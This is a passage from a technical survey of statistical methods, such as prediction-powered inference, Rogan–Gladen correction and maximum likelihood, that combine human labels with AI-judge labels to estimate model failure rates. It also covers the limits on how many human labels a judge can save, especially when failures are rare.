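where V̂ is the sample variance of the human labels and Ĉ the sample covariance. The subtracted term is a square, so it can't be negative. The tuned interval is therefore never wider than the one from human labels alone, even for a judge that flags at random and makes the true variance higher. An evaluator who looks at the narrower interval and concludes that the judge helped has learned nothing, because it would have come out narrower anyway.

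Mani and colleagues tested this on data from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. They estimated a proportion from yes-or-no labels, using predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, higher than any judge in the table of real judges above. At n = 20, the intervals from the unsplit method contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or from human labels alone. When they degraded the predictions to a correlation of 0.48, the intervals from cross-fitting contained the true value as often as those from human labels alone, but the unsplit method still fell short.

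### Remedies and their costs

Cross-fitting removes the bias because the weight applied to each half of the labels is computed from the other half. It loses some precision, since each λ comes from half as many labels. On the AlphaFold data, the unsplit method had a smaller error than human labels alone from n = 10, while the cross-fitted method did so from n = 20. For the predictors they tested, Mani and colleagues generally found a lower mean squared error without splitting. An evaluator who only wants a single best guess may prefer not to split, but one who wants to report an interval has good reason to split.

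The case for splitting is stronger when the evaluator fits more than one number. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation that fitted the whole prediction rule to the labelled data. Without cross-fitting or a variance correction, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time when 10% of the data had labels, and 84% when 20% did. With cross-fitting, coverage was slightly low at 10% and close to 95% at 20%.

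Eyre and Madras shrink the weight instead. They borrow ridge regression, which adds a constant α to the denominator:

λ̂ = Ĉ / (Var(J) + α)

They also divide by 1 + n/N, as before. The added constant pulls λ toward zero, and cross-validation on the labelled set determines how strongly. They tested this on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, each labelled by humans as a refusal or not. For each labelled-set size, they drew a small labelled set and 1,000 further outputs 350 times, and measured the average error of the estimated refusal rate.

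On the pooled data, every version of prediction-powered inference beat human labels alone, and the regularised versions cut the error by more than a quarter at the smallest sample sizes. The results for single models varied much more. Ordinary power tuning reduced the error by about 30% for one model but increased it by up to 20% for another, where ridge tuning reduced it by about 10%. The two models had a similar λ*, but Var(J) was half as large for the second. Eyre and Madras suspect this is why ordinary tuning failed there, since dividing by a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. If so, ordinary tuning is also risky for rare failures, because a judge that seldom flags anything has a small variance.

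Ridge tuning helped most with around 20 labels and converged to ordinary power tuning as the number of labels grew. However, it gives a good judge too little weight, and it still uses the same labels twice. Eyre and Madras measured only the error of the estimate, not the coverage of intervals.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, adjusts both the judge's weight, λ, and the interval. It re-estimates λ on 800 random resamples of the labelled set, then averages the original λ with the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5, giving the original a weight of n/(n + 20). It also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in λ. Arawjo first tried shrinking λ toward fixed targets, but a target of 1 made poor judges harmful again, and a target of 0 made too little use of good ones. In the same simulations, cross-fitting kept false-positive rates slightly closer to their nominal level, but it gave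 wider intervals and was less robust when the labelled outputs were not a random sample.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, but that minimum is not suitable for rare failures. The standard yes-or-no case in these simulations has a true rate of 50%, so 30 labels contain about 15 positives, whereas at θ = 1% they would most likely contain none.

An evaluator can also avoid estimating λ altogether by fixing it before seeing the labels. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the variance is flat near its minimum. A fixed weight λ keeps this share of the possible gain:

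1 − (λ/λ* − 1)²

Any weight between zero and twice λ* therefore beats human labels alone. This is also why the plain method, which uses a weight of 1, needs λ* to be above one half. For the example judge, any fixed guess from 0.15 to 0.35 keeps at least 70% of the gain at every sample size. Cross-fitting keeps 59% at 1,000 labels and does worse than human labels alone at 200. A fixed weight also makes the estimate exactly unbiased, and the variance formula no longer omits any uncertainty in λ.

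The guess must come from something other than the labelled set, such as an earlier evaluation with the same judge. Mani and colleagues recommend choosing among the methods in a similar way, by stating a plausible range for the judge's flag rate and for the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs, then computing which method has the lowest variance across that range. In their illustration, no method has the lowest variance across the whole range with 20 labels, but power tuning does with 50.

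## Correcting with the judge's estimated error rates

Unlike prediction-powered inference, a rival family of methods needs separate estimates of the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, which it uses to convert the flag rate into a failure rate. These methods come from medicine, where a screening test corresponds to the judge and the prevalence of a disease corresponds to the failure rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

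The flag rate is g = θr + (1−θ)a. Collecting the terms in θ gives g = a + θ(r−a), and solving for θ gives:

θ = (g − a)/(r − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. The numerator subtracts the flag rate expected for a model with no failures. The denominator rescales the result, because each extra percentage point of failures raises the flag rate by only r − a points.

For the example judge, the true rates give a failure rate of (2.58% − 2%)/0.58 = 1%. In practice, the evaluator must estimate r and a from the labelled set. In the earlier sample of 1,000 human labels, the judge caught six of ten failures and wrongly flagged 20 of 990 acceptable outputs, so the estimates are 60% for r and 2.02% for a. With a flag rate of 2.58% on 100,000 outputs, the formula then gives an estimated failure rate of 0.97%.

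That looks fine, but the sample was a typical one. If people labelled n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs, the large-sample variance is:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ g(1−g)/N + θ² r(1−r)/n₁ + (1−θ)² a(1−a)/n₀ ] / (r−a)²

If r and a were known exactly, only the first term would remain and the standard error would be 0.09 percentage points. When both are estimated from 1,000 human labels, the standard error is 0.81 points, compared with 0.31 from using those labels alone. About 88% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from error in estimating the false-alarm rate, even though 990 of the 1,000 labels are used to estimate it.

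The estimate can also be negative. If people find 26 or more false alarms among the 990 acceptable outputs, the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds the flag rate, which makes the numerator negative. This happens in about one sample in ten. The usual fix is to report zero, which makes little sense when people have found ten failures.

Smaller labeled samples can give much worse estimates. Suppose humans label 100 examples and find one failure, which the judge misses, and the judge wrongly flags two of the others. Estimated recall is then zero, the denominator is negative, and the formula gives a failure rate of −28%.

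The method is fragile when the judge is weak because it divides by r − a. Fiedler points out that this is a flaw of the formula rather than of the estimation problem, since power-tuned prediction-powered inference degrades more gracefully. If a judge flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often, Rogan–Gladen divides by zero, while power tuning's best weight is zero, which leaves only the human estimate. Fiedler also cites earlier work in epidemiology, a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

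### The same estimator with a larger weight

The two families are closer than they look. Within the labelled set, the judge's flag rate equals â + (r̂ − â) × (average human label) exactly. Substituting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives:

θ̂ = (average human label) + (average J on the judged set − average J on the labelled set)/(r̂ − â)

This correction is the tuned estimator from the previous section with λ = 1/(r̂ − â). For the example judge, this weight is about 1.72, whereas the best weight is 0.23.

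The variance is a parabola in λ with its minimum at λ*. For a very large judged set, λ* equals ρ²/(r − a), so the Rogan–Gladen weight of 1/(r − a) is too large by a factor of 1/ρ². For any judge better than chance, λ* is at most 1 and 1/(r − a) is at least 1. Plain prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1, so its variance lies between the minimum and the Rogan–Gladen variance. Chen and colleagues prove the same ordering by a longer route and show that Rogan–Gladen matches the plain method only if the judge is perfect.

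The tuned estimator's variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator's is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that variance. The table gives both ratios for the two running cases and the four judges that Wan and colleagues tested.

| Judge | ρ² | Tuned | Plain | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, frequent failures | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
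| Matching of refusal phrases | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Example judge, rare failures | 0.13 | 0.87 | 2.38 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.75 | 22.5 |

Rogan–Gladen therefore improves on human labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition in terms of the judge's error rates. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, its accuracy must be above 85% at θ = 50%, where the condition is easiest to meet, and above 99% at θ = 1%.

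Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

They still recommend the formula because it stays unbiased when the labelled and judged sets have different failure rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A later section discusses this advantage. When both sets are random samples from the same distribution, there seems to be little reason to use Rogan–Gladen.

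### An interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates

An evaluator who uses the formula needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in all three estimated quantities. Computing the interval from the judged set alone treats r̂ and â as known, which in the example would make it about nine times too narrow.

Lee and colleagues use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for disease prevalence. It applies the variance formula above to adjusted counts. The evaluator adds one flagged and one unflagged output to the labelled failures, the same to the labelled acceptable outputs, and about two of each kind to the judged set. These additions matter most when the judge catches every labelled failure, because the estimated variance of recall would otherwise be zero, however few failures people had found. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly and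 cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

For the sample above, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.6%, after its lower end is raised from −0.7%. The human labels alone gave an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, and its coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate from 0% to 100%. But they assigned 100 of the human labels to each class. A random sample of 200 outputs from a model that fails 1% of the time would contain about two failures, so these simulations provide little evidence about how the interval performs when failures are rare. They also propose choosing how many outputs of each class to label, which requires some way of finding failures to label.

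### Borrowing error rates from another model

We can measure the judge's recall and false-alarm rate once and reuse them for every model it grades only if those rates are the same for every model. If they are, reusing them saves a lot of labelling.

Suppose the example judge has a false-alarm rate of 2% on an old model and 1.5% on a new one, perhaps because the new model writes more clearly. The old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 1.5%. The judge flags 2.38% of the new model's outputs, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of (2.38% − 2%)/0.58, or about 0.65%. The new model then looks better than the old one even though it fails more often, and more judge labels would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

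Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject knowledge benchmark, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. In mathematics, r − a was fairly similar for the two models. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's; with Gemma 4, it was 0.18 and 0.53. Using the same error rates for both models made the estimated difference in accuracy confidently negative when the true difference was positive.

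In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the gap in judge quality between the two models was large enough. Fiedler recommends reporting r − a for each model, with an interval, before sharing a correction. This is sensible, but it requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the expected saving. An interval for the difference between the models that includes zero doesn't justify sharing, since a small labelled set will nearly always produce one.

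### Maximum likelihood

Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so it gives no direct weight to the ten failures people found in 1,000 outputs. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the values of θ, r and a that make all the observed counts most probable.

Write n₁₁ for the labelled failures that the judge flagged, n₁₀ for those it missed, n₀₁ for false alarms and n₀₀ for acceptable outputs it passed. In the judged set, it flagged F of N outputs. The log-likelihood is:

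n₁₁ log(θr) + n₁₀ log(θ(1−r)) + n₀₁ log((1−θ)a) + n₀₀ log((1−θ)(1−a)) + F log(g) + (N−F) log(1−g)

where g = θr + (1−θ)a as before. Chen and colleagues suggest maximising this numerically, but for a yes-or-no judge there is a shortcut. The same model can be written in terms of the flag rate, the failure rate among flagged outputs and the failure rate among unflagged ones. The likelihood then splits into separate parts. All the judge labels together determine the flag rate, and the labelled set alone determines the other two. The answer is Tenenbein's 1970 estimator with the flag rate pooled across both sets, which gives 1.00% on the running sample.

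Chen and colleagues also consider an estimator built from the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how far a single observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance. In this problem it leads to a simple recipe:

1. Replace each judge label with the failure rate that people found among outputs with that label.
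2. Average these values over all outputs, labelled or not.
3. Add the average remaining error, measured on the labelled set.

With a yes-or-no judge, the third step adds nothing, because the values in the first step are the labelled set's own averages and the errors cancel within each group. The result is again Tenenbein's estimator.

Chen and colleagues prove that all three methods have the same large-sample variance when power tuning uses the best λ. No well-behaved estimator can do better without further assumptions. Power tuning matches the other two methods because a yes-or-no label takes only two values. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a single slope, λ, is enough to turn flags into failure rates. Maximum likelihood models the judge's errors and power tuning doesn't, but the error model adds no information. A two-by-two table of probabilities has only three free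 numbers, and θ, r and a can reproduce any such table. Modelling the judge's errors helps only if the evaluator knows something about r or a that is not in the data.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with judges that were 60% to 80% accurate and true rates from 10% to 90%. The efficient-influence-function and power-tuned intervals were nearly identical, and both were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. With a 60%-accurate judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the efficient-influence-function intervals.

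They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Power tuning, maximum likelihood, efficient influence function | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
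| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide covers most of the possible range, so its 100% coverage is unsurprising. The comparison omits intervals computed from the human labels alone. With only 41 to 49 human labels per model pair, the standard formula gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26. The judges were weak, with r − a between 0.14 and 0.46, and even the efficient methods probably gained nothing from them.

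### Constraining the judge's error rates

If r and a were known exactly, maximum likelihood would be far more precise. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.29 points to 0.08. Shen and colleagues try to gain some of this precision by restricting r and a to plausible ranges and maximising the likelihood within them.

They take the ranges from the labelled set. Starting from a uniform prior on each error rate, they compute the interval that holds 75% of the posterior probability. For the running sample, the ranges are about 42% to 74% for recall and about 1.6% to 2.6% for the false-alarm rate. The bounds change the estimate only if the unconstrained fit falls outside them, which can happen when the flag rates of the labelled and judged sets disagree. Here the fit is well inside both ranges, so the constrained estimate is also 1.00%.

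The price is bias. Shen and colleagues work it out for the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes r and a at single values. If those values are too high by δᵣ and δₐ, and both errors are small, their result is equivalent to:

Bias ≈ −K × [θδᵣ + (1−θ)δₐ]/(r − a), where K = ρ²N/(n + ρ²N)

K is 0.93 in the example. An error in recall affects the estimate in proportion to the share of outputs that are failures, and an error in the false-alarm rate in proportion to the share that are acceptable. So at θ = 1%, an error in the false-alarm rate matters 99 times as much as an equal error in recall. Using a false-alarm rate of 2.1% instead of 2% lowers the estimate by 0.16 points. Recall would have to be set at 70% instead of 60% to lower it by the same amount.

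More data does not remove this bias, so fixed values help only while they reduce variance by more than the squared bias. In the example, with recall fixed correctly, the assumed false-alarm rate has to be within about 0.18 percentage points of the true rate. Measuring it with a standard error that small would take more than 6,000 labelled acceptable outputs. An organisation that has used the same judge for years may have that many, but it then faces Fiedler's problem of whether the rate carries over to the new model.

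Shen and colleagues tested the version with ranges on two datasets. On Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified a comment, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On both datasets, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with power tuning and the efficient-influence-function estimator. Fitting the model separately within bands of the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

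A 9% reduction has about the same effect as 10% more human labels. The 30% figure also reflects the split into confidence bands and a rule for choosing which outputs people label, so the constraints account for only part of it. The method is also puzzling, because its ranges come from the same human labels that the likelihood already uses and so contain no new information about the judge. They may still stabilize the estimate in small samples, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this reuse of the data.

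### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes the evaluator needs a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether a model's failure rate is below some limit θ₀. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the error-rate approach into a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. They assume that the failure rate is at least θ₀, and certify the model only if the judge's flag rate is too low to be consistent with that assumption.

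First they convert the limit into the flag rate that a model exactly at the limit would produce:

g₀ = â + (r̂ − â)θ₀

Then they subtract a margin for uncertainty in the flag rate and in both error rates. For a test at the 5% level, the model passes if its flag rate is below:

g₀ − 1.645 √( g₀(1−g₀)/N + θ₀² r̂(1−r̂)/n₁ + (1−θ₀)² â(1−â)/n₀ )

With a limit of 2% in the running sample, the judge would flag about 3.18% of outputs from a model at the limit, and the margin lowers the threshold to 2.29%. The observed flag rate is 2.58%, which is above the threshold, so the model does not pass. It would have passed on the human labels alone, because a model that fails 2% of the time has about a 1% chance of producing ten or fewer failures in 1,000 outputs.

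Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test has more power than one based on human labels alone. When the true rate is close to the limit, this condition reduces to ρ² > ½, the same as for Rogan–Gladen. When the true rate is further below the limit, the judge must be somewhat better.

Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the probability of certifying a model that should fail by the chosen 5% plus error terms of order 1/√N, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with no stated constants. This is weaker than their description of it as a finite-sample guarantee suggests. With ten labelled failures, 1/√n₁ is 0.32, so the theorem alone can't rule out an error rate well above 5%. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds as future work.

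In their experiments on synthetic data, Jigsaw, SafeRLHF and a hate-speech dataset, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power, especially with poor judges. No practical method matched a version of their own test that used the judge's true error rates. They call this difference the "Oracle Gap", which constrained maximum likelihood is also meant to narrow.

Feng and colleagues accept the loss of power because their test shows how the judge errs, which helps an evaluator choose a better judge. But an evaluator can compute r̂ and â from the labelled set whichever test they run, so they can report the judge's error rates and still use power tuning to estimate the failure rate.

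## How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that any method of combining human and judge labels can save when the labels are yes-or-no. They find that for many evaluations of new models, a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

### No unbiased estimator does better than power tuning

Chen and colleagues' optimality result applies to large samples, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that holds at every sample size. When n outputs have both human and judge labels and N more have only judge labels, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, λ*.

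Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which converts the information in a dataset into a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. They write the probability of each possible observation in terms of the failure rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate, add up the information from all n + N outputs, and solve for the minimum variance of θ̂. This minimum equals the variance of power tuning at λ*, so no unbiased estimator can have a sample efficiency factor above 1/(1−ρ²).

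There are legitimate ways around this limit:

- A biased estimator, such as constrained maximum likelihood, can have a smaller total error.
- The theorem covers methods that look only at the labels. A method that also models how the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt has more information.
- The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Choosing which outputs they label can save more.

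### Where the factor of two comes from

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. The factor is therefore at most 2, even with unlimited judge labels.

The assumption is meant for tasks where grading an answer is about as hard as giving one. If a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by answering the questions itself, its agreement with the truth equals its own accuracy. Any new model that is more accurate than the judge then meets the assumption.

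Their proof for yes-or-no labels is a long search for a maximum. A shorter argument, close to the one they use for graded scores, shows where the two comes from:

1. Sort the outputs by the judge's label. In a group where a share p are failures, the human labels have variance p(1−p). Averaged over the two groups, this is the variance that the judge cannot remove.
2. Either p or 1−p is at least one half, so p(1−p) is at least half of the smaller one. The smaller one is the error rate of someone who always guesses the group's more common label.
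3. The variance that remains is therefore at least half the error rate of the best possible guess from the judge's label.
4. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures, no guess beats "this is never a failure", which is wrong with frequency θ. (Agreement of at least 50% rules out a judge whose labels would work better reversed.)
5. So at least θ/2 of the variance remains, out of the original θ(1−θ). The factor is at most 2(1−θ).

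This cap is 1.98 for a model that fails 1% of the time and 1.6 for one that fails 20% of the time. A judge reaches it only by catching every failure and raising exactly one false alarm per failure.

A judge that meets the assumption can reach Arawjo's suggested ρ² of 0.4 only if the model fails less than about 17% of the time, and even then its ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

If a judge makes ε mistakes for every failure, with ε below one, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. This limit rises as the judge makes fewer mistakes.

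### When the assumption fails

The cap of two disappears when the judge agrees with people more often than the model succeeds. This can happen for several reasons.

Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can run a program against a set of tests doesn't need to be able to write the program. There may also be enough training data to build a specialised grader, or the model being evaluated may be weak. Dorner and colleagues point out that companies deploy weaker models to save money, and a strong judge can save a lot of labels when grading them.

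Multiple-choice questions may also be an exception to the cap, even when the judge does worse than the model on the test. If the model and the judge choose different wrong answers, the judge still correctly marks the model's answer as wrong, so its grades can be correct more often than its own answers.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose a new model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge does, plus some more. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and approves the answer, so it objects only to correct answers. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor is then at most 1.125. Ranking several such models by the judge's raw labels would reverse their true order.

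### A model that succeeds 99% of the time

When failures are rare, the assumption has little to do with which model is more capable. If a model succeeds on 99% of outputs, the factor can exceed two only if the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of them. With a judge that mislabels one output in fifty, the factor can't exceed two, even if the judge is far more capable than the model it grades.

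Agreement above 99% is necessary but not sufficient, because the kind of mistake the judge makes also matters. The table gives the sample efficiency factor at θ = 1%, with the best λ and a very large judged set.

| Agreement with people | All mistakes are false alarms | Half are false alarms, half are misses | All mistakes are misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 1.98 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 99.5% | 2.97 | 2.27 | 1.99 |
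| 99.8% | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 99.9% | 10.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 |

To save nine in ten human labels, the judge would have to agree with people on about 99.9% of outputs. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, the same saving would require about 99.99% agreement.

Missed failures reduce a judge's usefulness more than false alarms do here. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for any judge better than chance, ρ² can't exceed the recall. A judge that catches 60% of failures can therefore increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 2.5, even if it never raises a false alarm.

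The theorem also applies to human graders. If a second person read every output and disagreed with the first on 1% of them, the second person's labels could at most double the value of the first person's. For many kinds of misbehaviour, two careful people may not agree on as many as 99.9% of outputs.

### Measurements on MMLU and MT-Bench

In 2024, Dorner and colleagues measured correlations for language-model judges on three benchmarks and computed the best possible savings factor from each. They assumed unlimited judge labels and a perfectly chosen λ, so actual savings would be smaller.

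| Benchmark | Judges | Models graded | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | Below 2, often well below |
| MMLU | The strongest of these judges | Llama 2 7B | Above 2 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude v1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three 13-billion-parameter models | Below 2, close to it for some models |
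| TruthfulQA | Palmyra X, the strongest model tested | Llama 2 7B, the weakest | Below 2 |

On MMLU, the judge answered each question itself and marked the model right if their answers matched. On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, experts and GPT-4 each decided which of two models had given the better response, and a loss counted as a failure.

Failures were common in both MMLU and MT-Bench. Even GPT-4 got 16% of the MMLU questions wrong. On MT-Bench, half of all results are losses because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

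The cap also held up in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With GPT-4 as the judge, the factor on MMLU stayed below two even when it graded Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Replacing a judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it assigned to the model's answer raised the factors, but pushed only one more model's factor above two, and only slightly.

All of these models are now obsolete. A 2026 judge would no doubt save more labels on them, but that is little evidence of how much it would save on a 2026 model. The theorem's cap depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it grades, so the cap does not rise if both improve together.

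### Other measured savings

The earliest figures come from Chaganty and colleagues, who collected about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to questions. Using the automatic metrics of 2018 reduced the number of human labels they needed by 7–13%. People marked about a quarter of the distinct answers as incorrect.

Inconsistent human labels also limited the savings. When Chaganty and colleagues averaged two or three people's judgements to remove much of this noise, the savings factor rose from about 1.1 to between 1.4 and 1.7 with the same metrics. Their formula shows that even with a perfect metric, the factor can't exceed (1+γ)/γ, where γ is the variance due to annotators divided by the variance due to real differences in quality. For the question-answering task γ was 0.95, which gives a second cap of about 2.

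*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It used each classifier's confidence in its own answer, rather than a separate judge, to predict whether that answer was right. This raised the effective number of human labels by about 50%. Classifiers of this type get between a fifth and a third of ImageNet images wrong. The plain and tuned methods did about equally well, which suggests that the confidence scores were already close to the right scale.

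Two studies from 2026 report smaller or similar savings. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the share of the top four product search results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 others cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, as much as having 1.6 times as many human-labelled queries would. For the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku, the equivalent figure was 1.3 times. Divekar doesn't report the share of irrelevant results, but a standard error of 4.45 points from 30 queries is possible only if at least 6% were irrelevant, so failures were not very rare.

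Sonnet's judge labels cost $946 and were worth about 18 more human-labelled queries, or roughly $50 each. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries worked nearly as well as 60,000, so judging only 3,000 would cut the cost to less than $3 per equivalent human-labelled query.

The same approach also helped in a production search system. Divekar and Majumder (2026) developed it in *PRECISE* to test whether rewriting users' queries improved search results. Using 100 queries labelled by humans and 8,400 labelled by the judge, they correctly identified the best of three versions, as a later live test on customers confirmed. They could not tell the versions apart using the judge alone, and they don't say whether the 100 human labels alone would have been enough.

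Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six machine-translation datasets. They were estimating the difference in quality between two translation systems, so the share of human labels a metric saves is the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. The best metric on each dataset saved 9–19%. GEMBA, which asks a language model to grade the translation, saved 6–9% on the three datasets where they tested it, and the older word-overlap metric BLEU saved 0.3–4%. The human scores were on a graded scale, not pass/fail, so they give no failure rate.

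A metric can rank systems very well and still save few human labels. On the Japanese–English data, XLsim ranked first of 35 metrics at predicting the systems' average scores but 19th in labels saved. Errors on individual translations cancel out in a system's average, but prediction-powered inference depends on the metric's accuracy on each translation.

Gao and colleagues also saw the small-sample overconfidence that Mani and colleagues described. In simulations with 20 human labels and no real difference between the systems, the standard prediction-powered test gave false positives up to 12% of the time, despite being set to a 5% error rate. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which compares the observed result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the score differences.

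Put on the same scale, the measurements are:

| Source | Judge | How common failures were | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Word-overlap and similarity metrics | About a quarter of answers | 1.08–1.15 |
| Boyeau and colleagues | The classifier's own confidence | A fifth to a third of images | About 1.5 |
| Divekar | Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 6% of results | 1.6 |
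| Divekar | Claude 3 Haiku | At least 6% of results | 1.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Best metric on each dataset | Graded scores | 1.10–1.23 |
| Gao and colleagues | GEMBA | Graded scores | 1.07–1.10 |

None of these reaches two, and none comes from a setting where failures were known to be rare.

### Judges of safety failures

These studies did not measure safety failures. The table sets the judges from earlier sections against the cap, and adds factors for the *SARSteer* judge and for Collot and colleagues' three judges, calculated in the same way as the others. (One of Collot and colleagues' datasets concerns response format instead of safety.)

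| Judge | Model's success rate | Agreement with people | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* judge | 62.8% | 90.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.4% | 97.8% | 2.7 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 95.4% | 96.7% | 2.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.4% | 97.4% | 1.8 |
| Collot and colleagues, cautious judge | 80.0% | 84.0% | 1.2 |
| Collot and colleagues, judge A | 91.7% | 84.7% | 1.2 |
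| Collot and colleagues, judge B | 91.7% | 89.5% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.4% | 92.3% | 1.04 |

The three judges that agree with people less often than the model succeeds save few human labels, as the theorem implies. The cap does not apply to the other five, but only two of them clearly reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two. The cautious judge never flags a success as a failure, but it misses four out of five failures and saves no more labels than judges A and B.

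Llama Guard 3 gives the most encouraging result, a factor of 2.7. Its developers trained it specifically to recognise unsafe content, which is one of the exceptions that Dorner and colleagues describe. However, the result rests on only 48 harmful responses, which came from an automated attack that made the models fail far more often than they would in ordinary use.

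## Why the savings vanish when failures are rare

Llama Guard 3 reached a sample efficiency factor of 2.7 on data where 4.6% of responses were harmful. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the factor would be about 1.4 on a model that fails 1% of the time and 1.04 on one that fails 0.1% of the time. The factor would fall because the judge's labels would correlate less with the human labels, since that correlation depends on the failure rate as well as on the judge.

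### The correlation from the two-by-two table

The squared correlation ρ² is the squared covariance of the two labels divided by the product of their variances. The table of human and judge labels supplies all three:

- Human labels have variance θ(1−θ).
- Judge labels have variance g(1−g), where g = θr + (1−θ)a is the flag rate.
- Both labels equal 1 on a share θr of outputs, so the covariance is θr − θg. Substituting for g turns this into θ(1−θ)(r−a).

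Therefore:

ρ² = θ(1−θ)(r−a)² / (g(1−g))

For the example judge (60% recall, 2% false alarms) at θ = 1%, this is 0.0099 × 0.3364 / 0.0251, or 0.13. Shen and colleagues use the same expression for language-model judges.

The fullest account of how prediction-powered inference performs when the event is rare comes from electrical engineering. In *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, Iyanda and Arief (2026) estimate how often car charging will overload a local power line. Their grid simulator takes a lot of computation to run, so it corresponds to the human labels. A classifier that predicts an overload from the temperature, the load forecast and a storm warning corresponds to the judge. They use the classifier as a control variate and note that when its average comes from a pool of unsimulated days, their estimator is algebraically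 the same as tuned prediction-powered inference.

They also write, a little too strongly, that earlier work on these methods had not considered rare yes-or-no events. Angelopoulos and colleagues warned in 2023 that the plain method needs a more accurate model when the outcome varies less: an error rate below 25% if the outcome occurs half the time, and below about 9.5% if it occurs 10% of the time. Tuning removes this threshold, but the savings still shrink as the outcome becomes rarer.

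### Two limits

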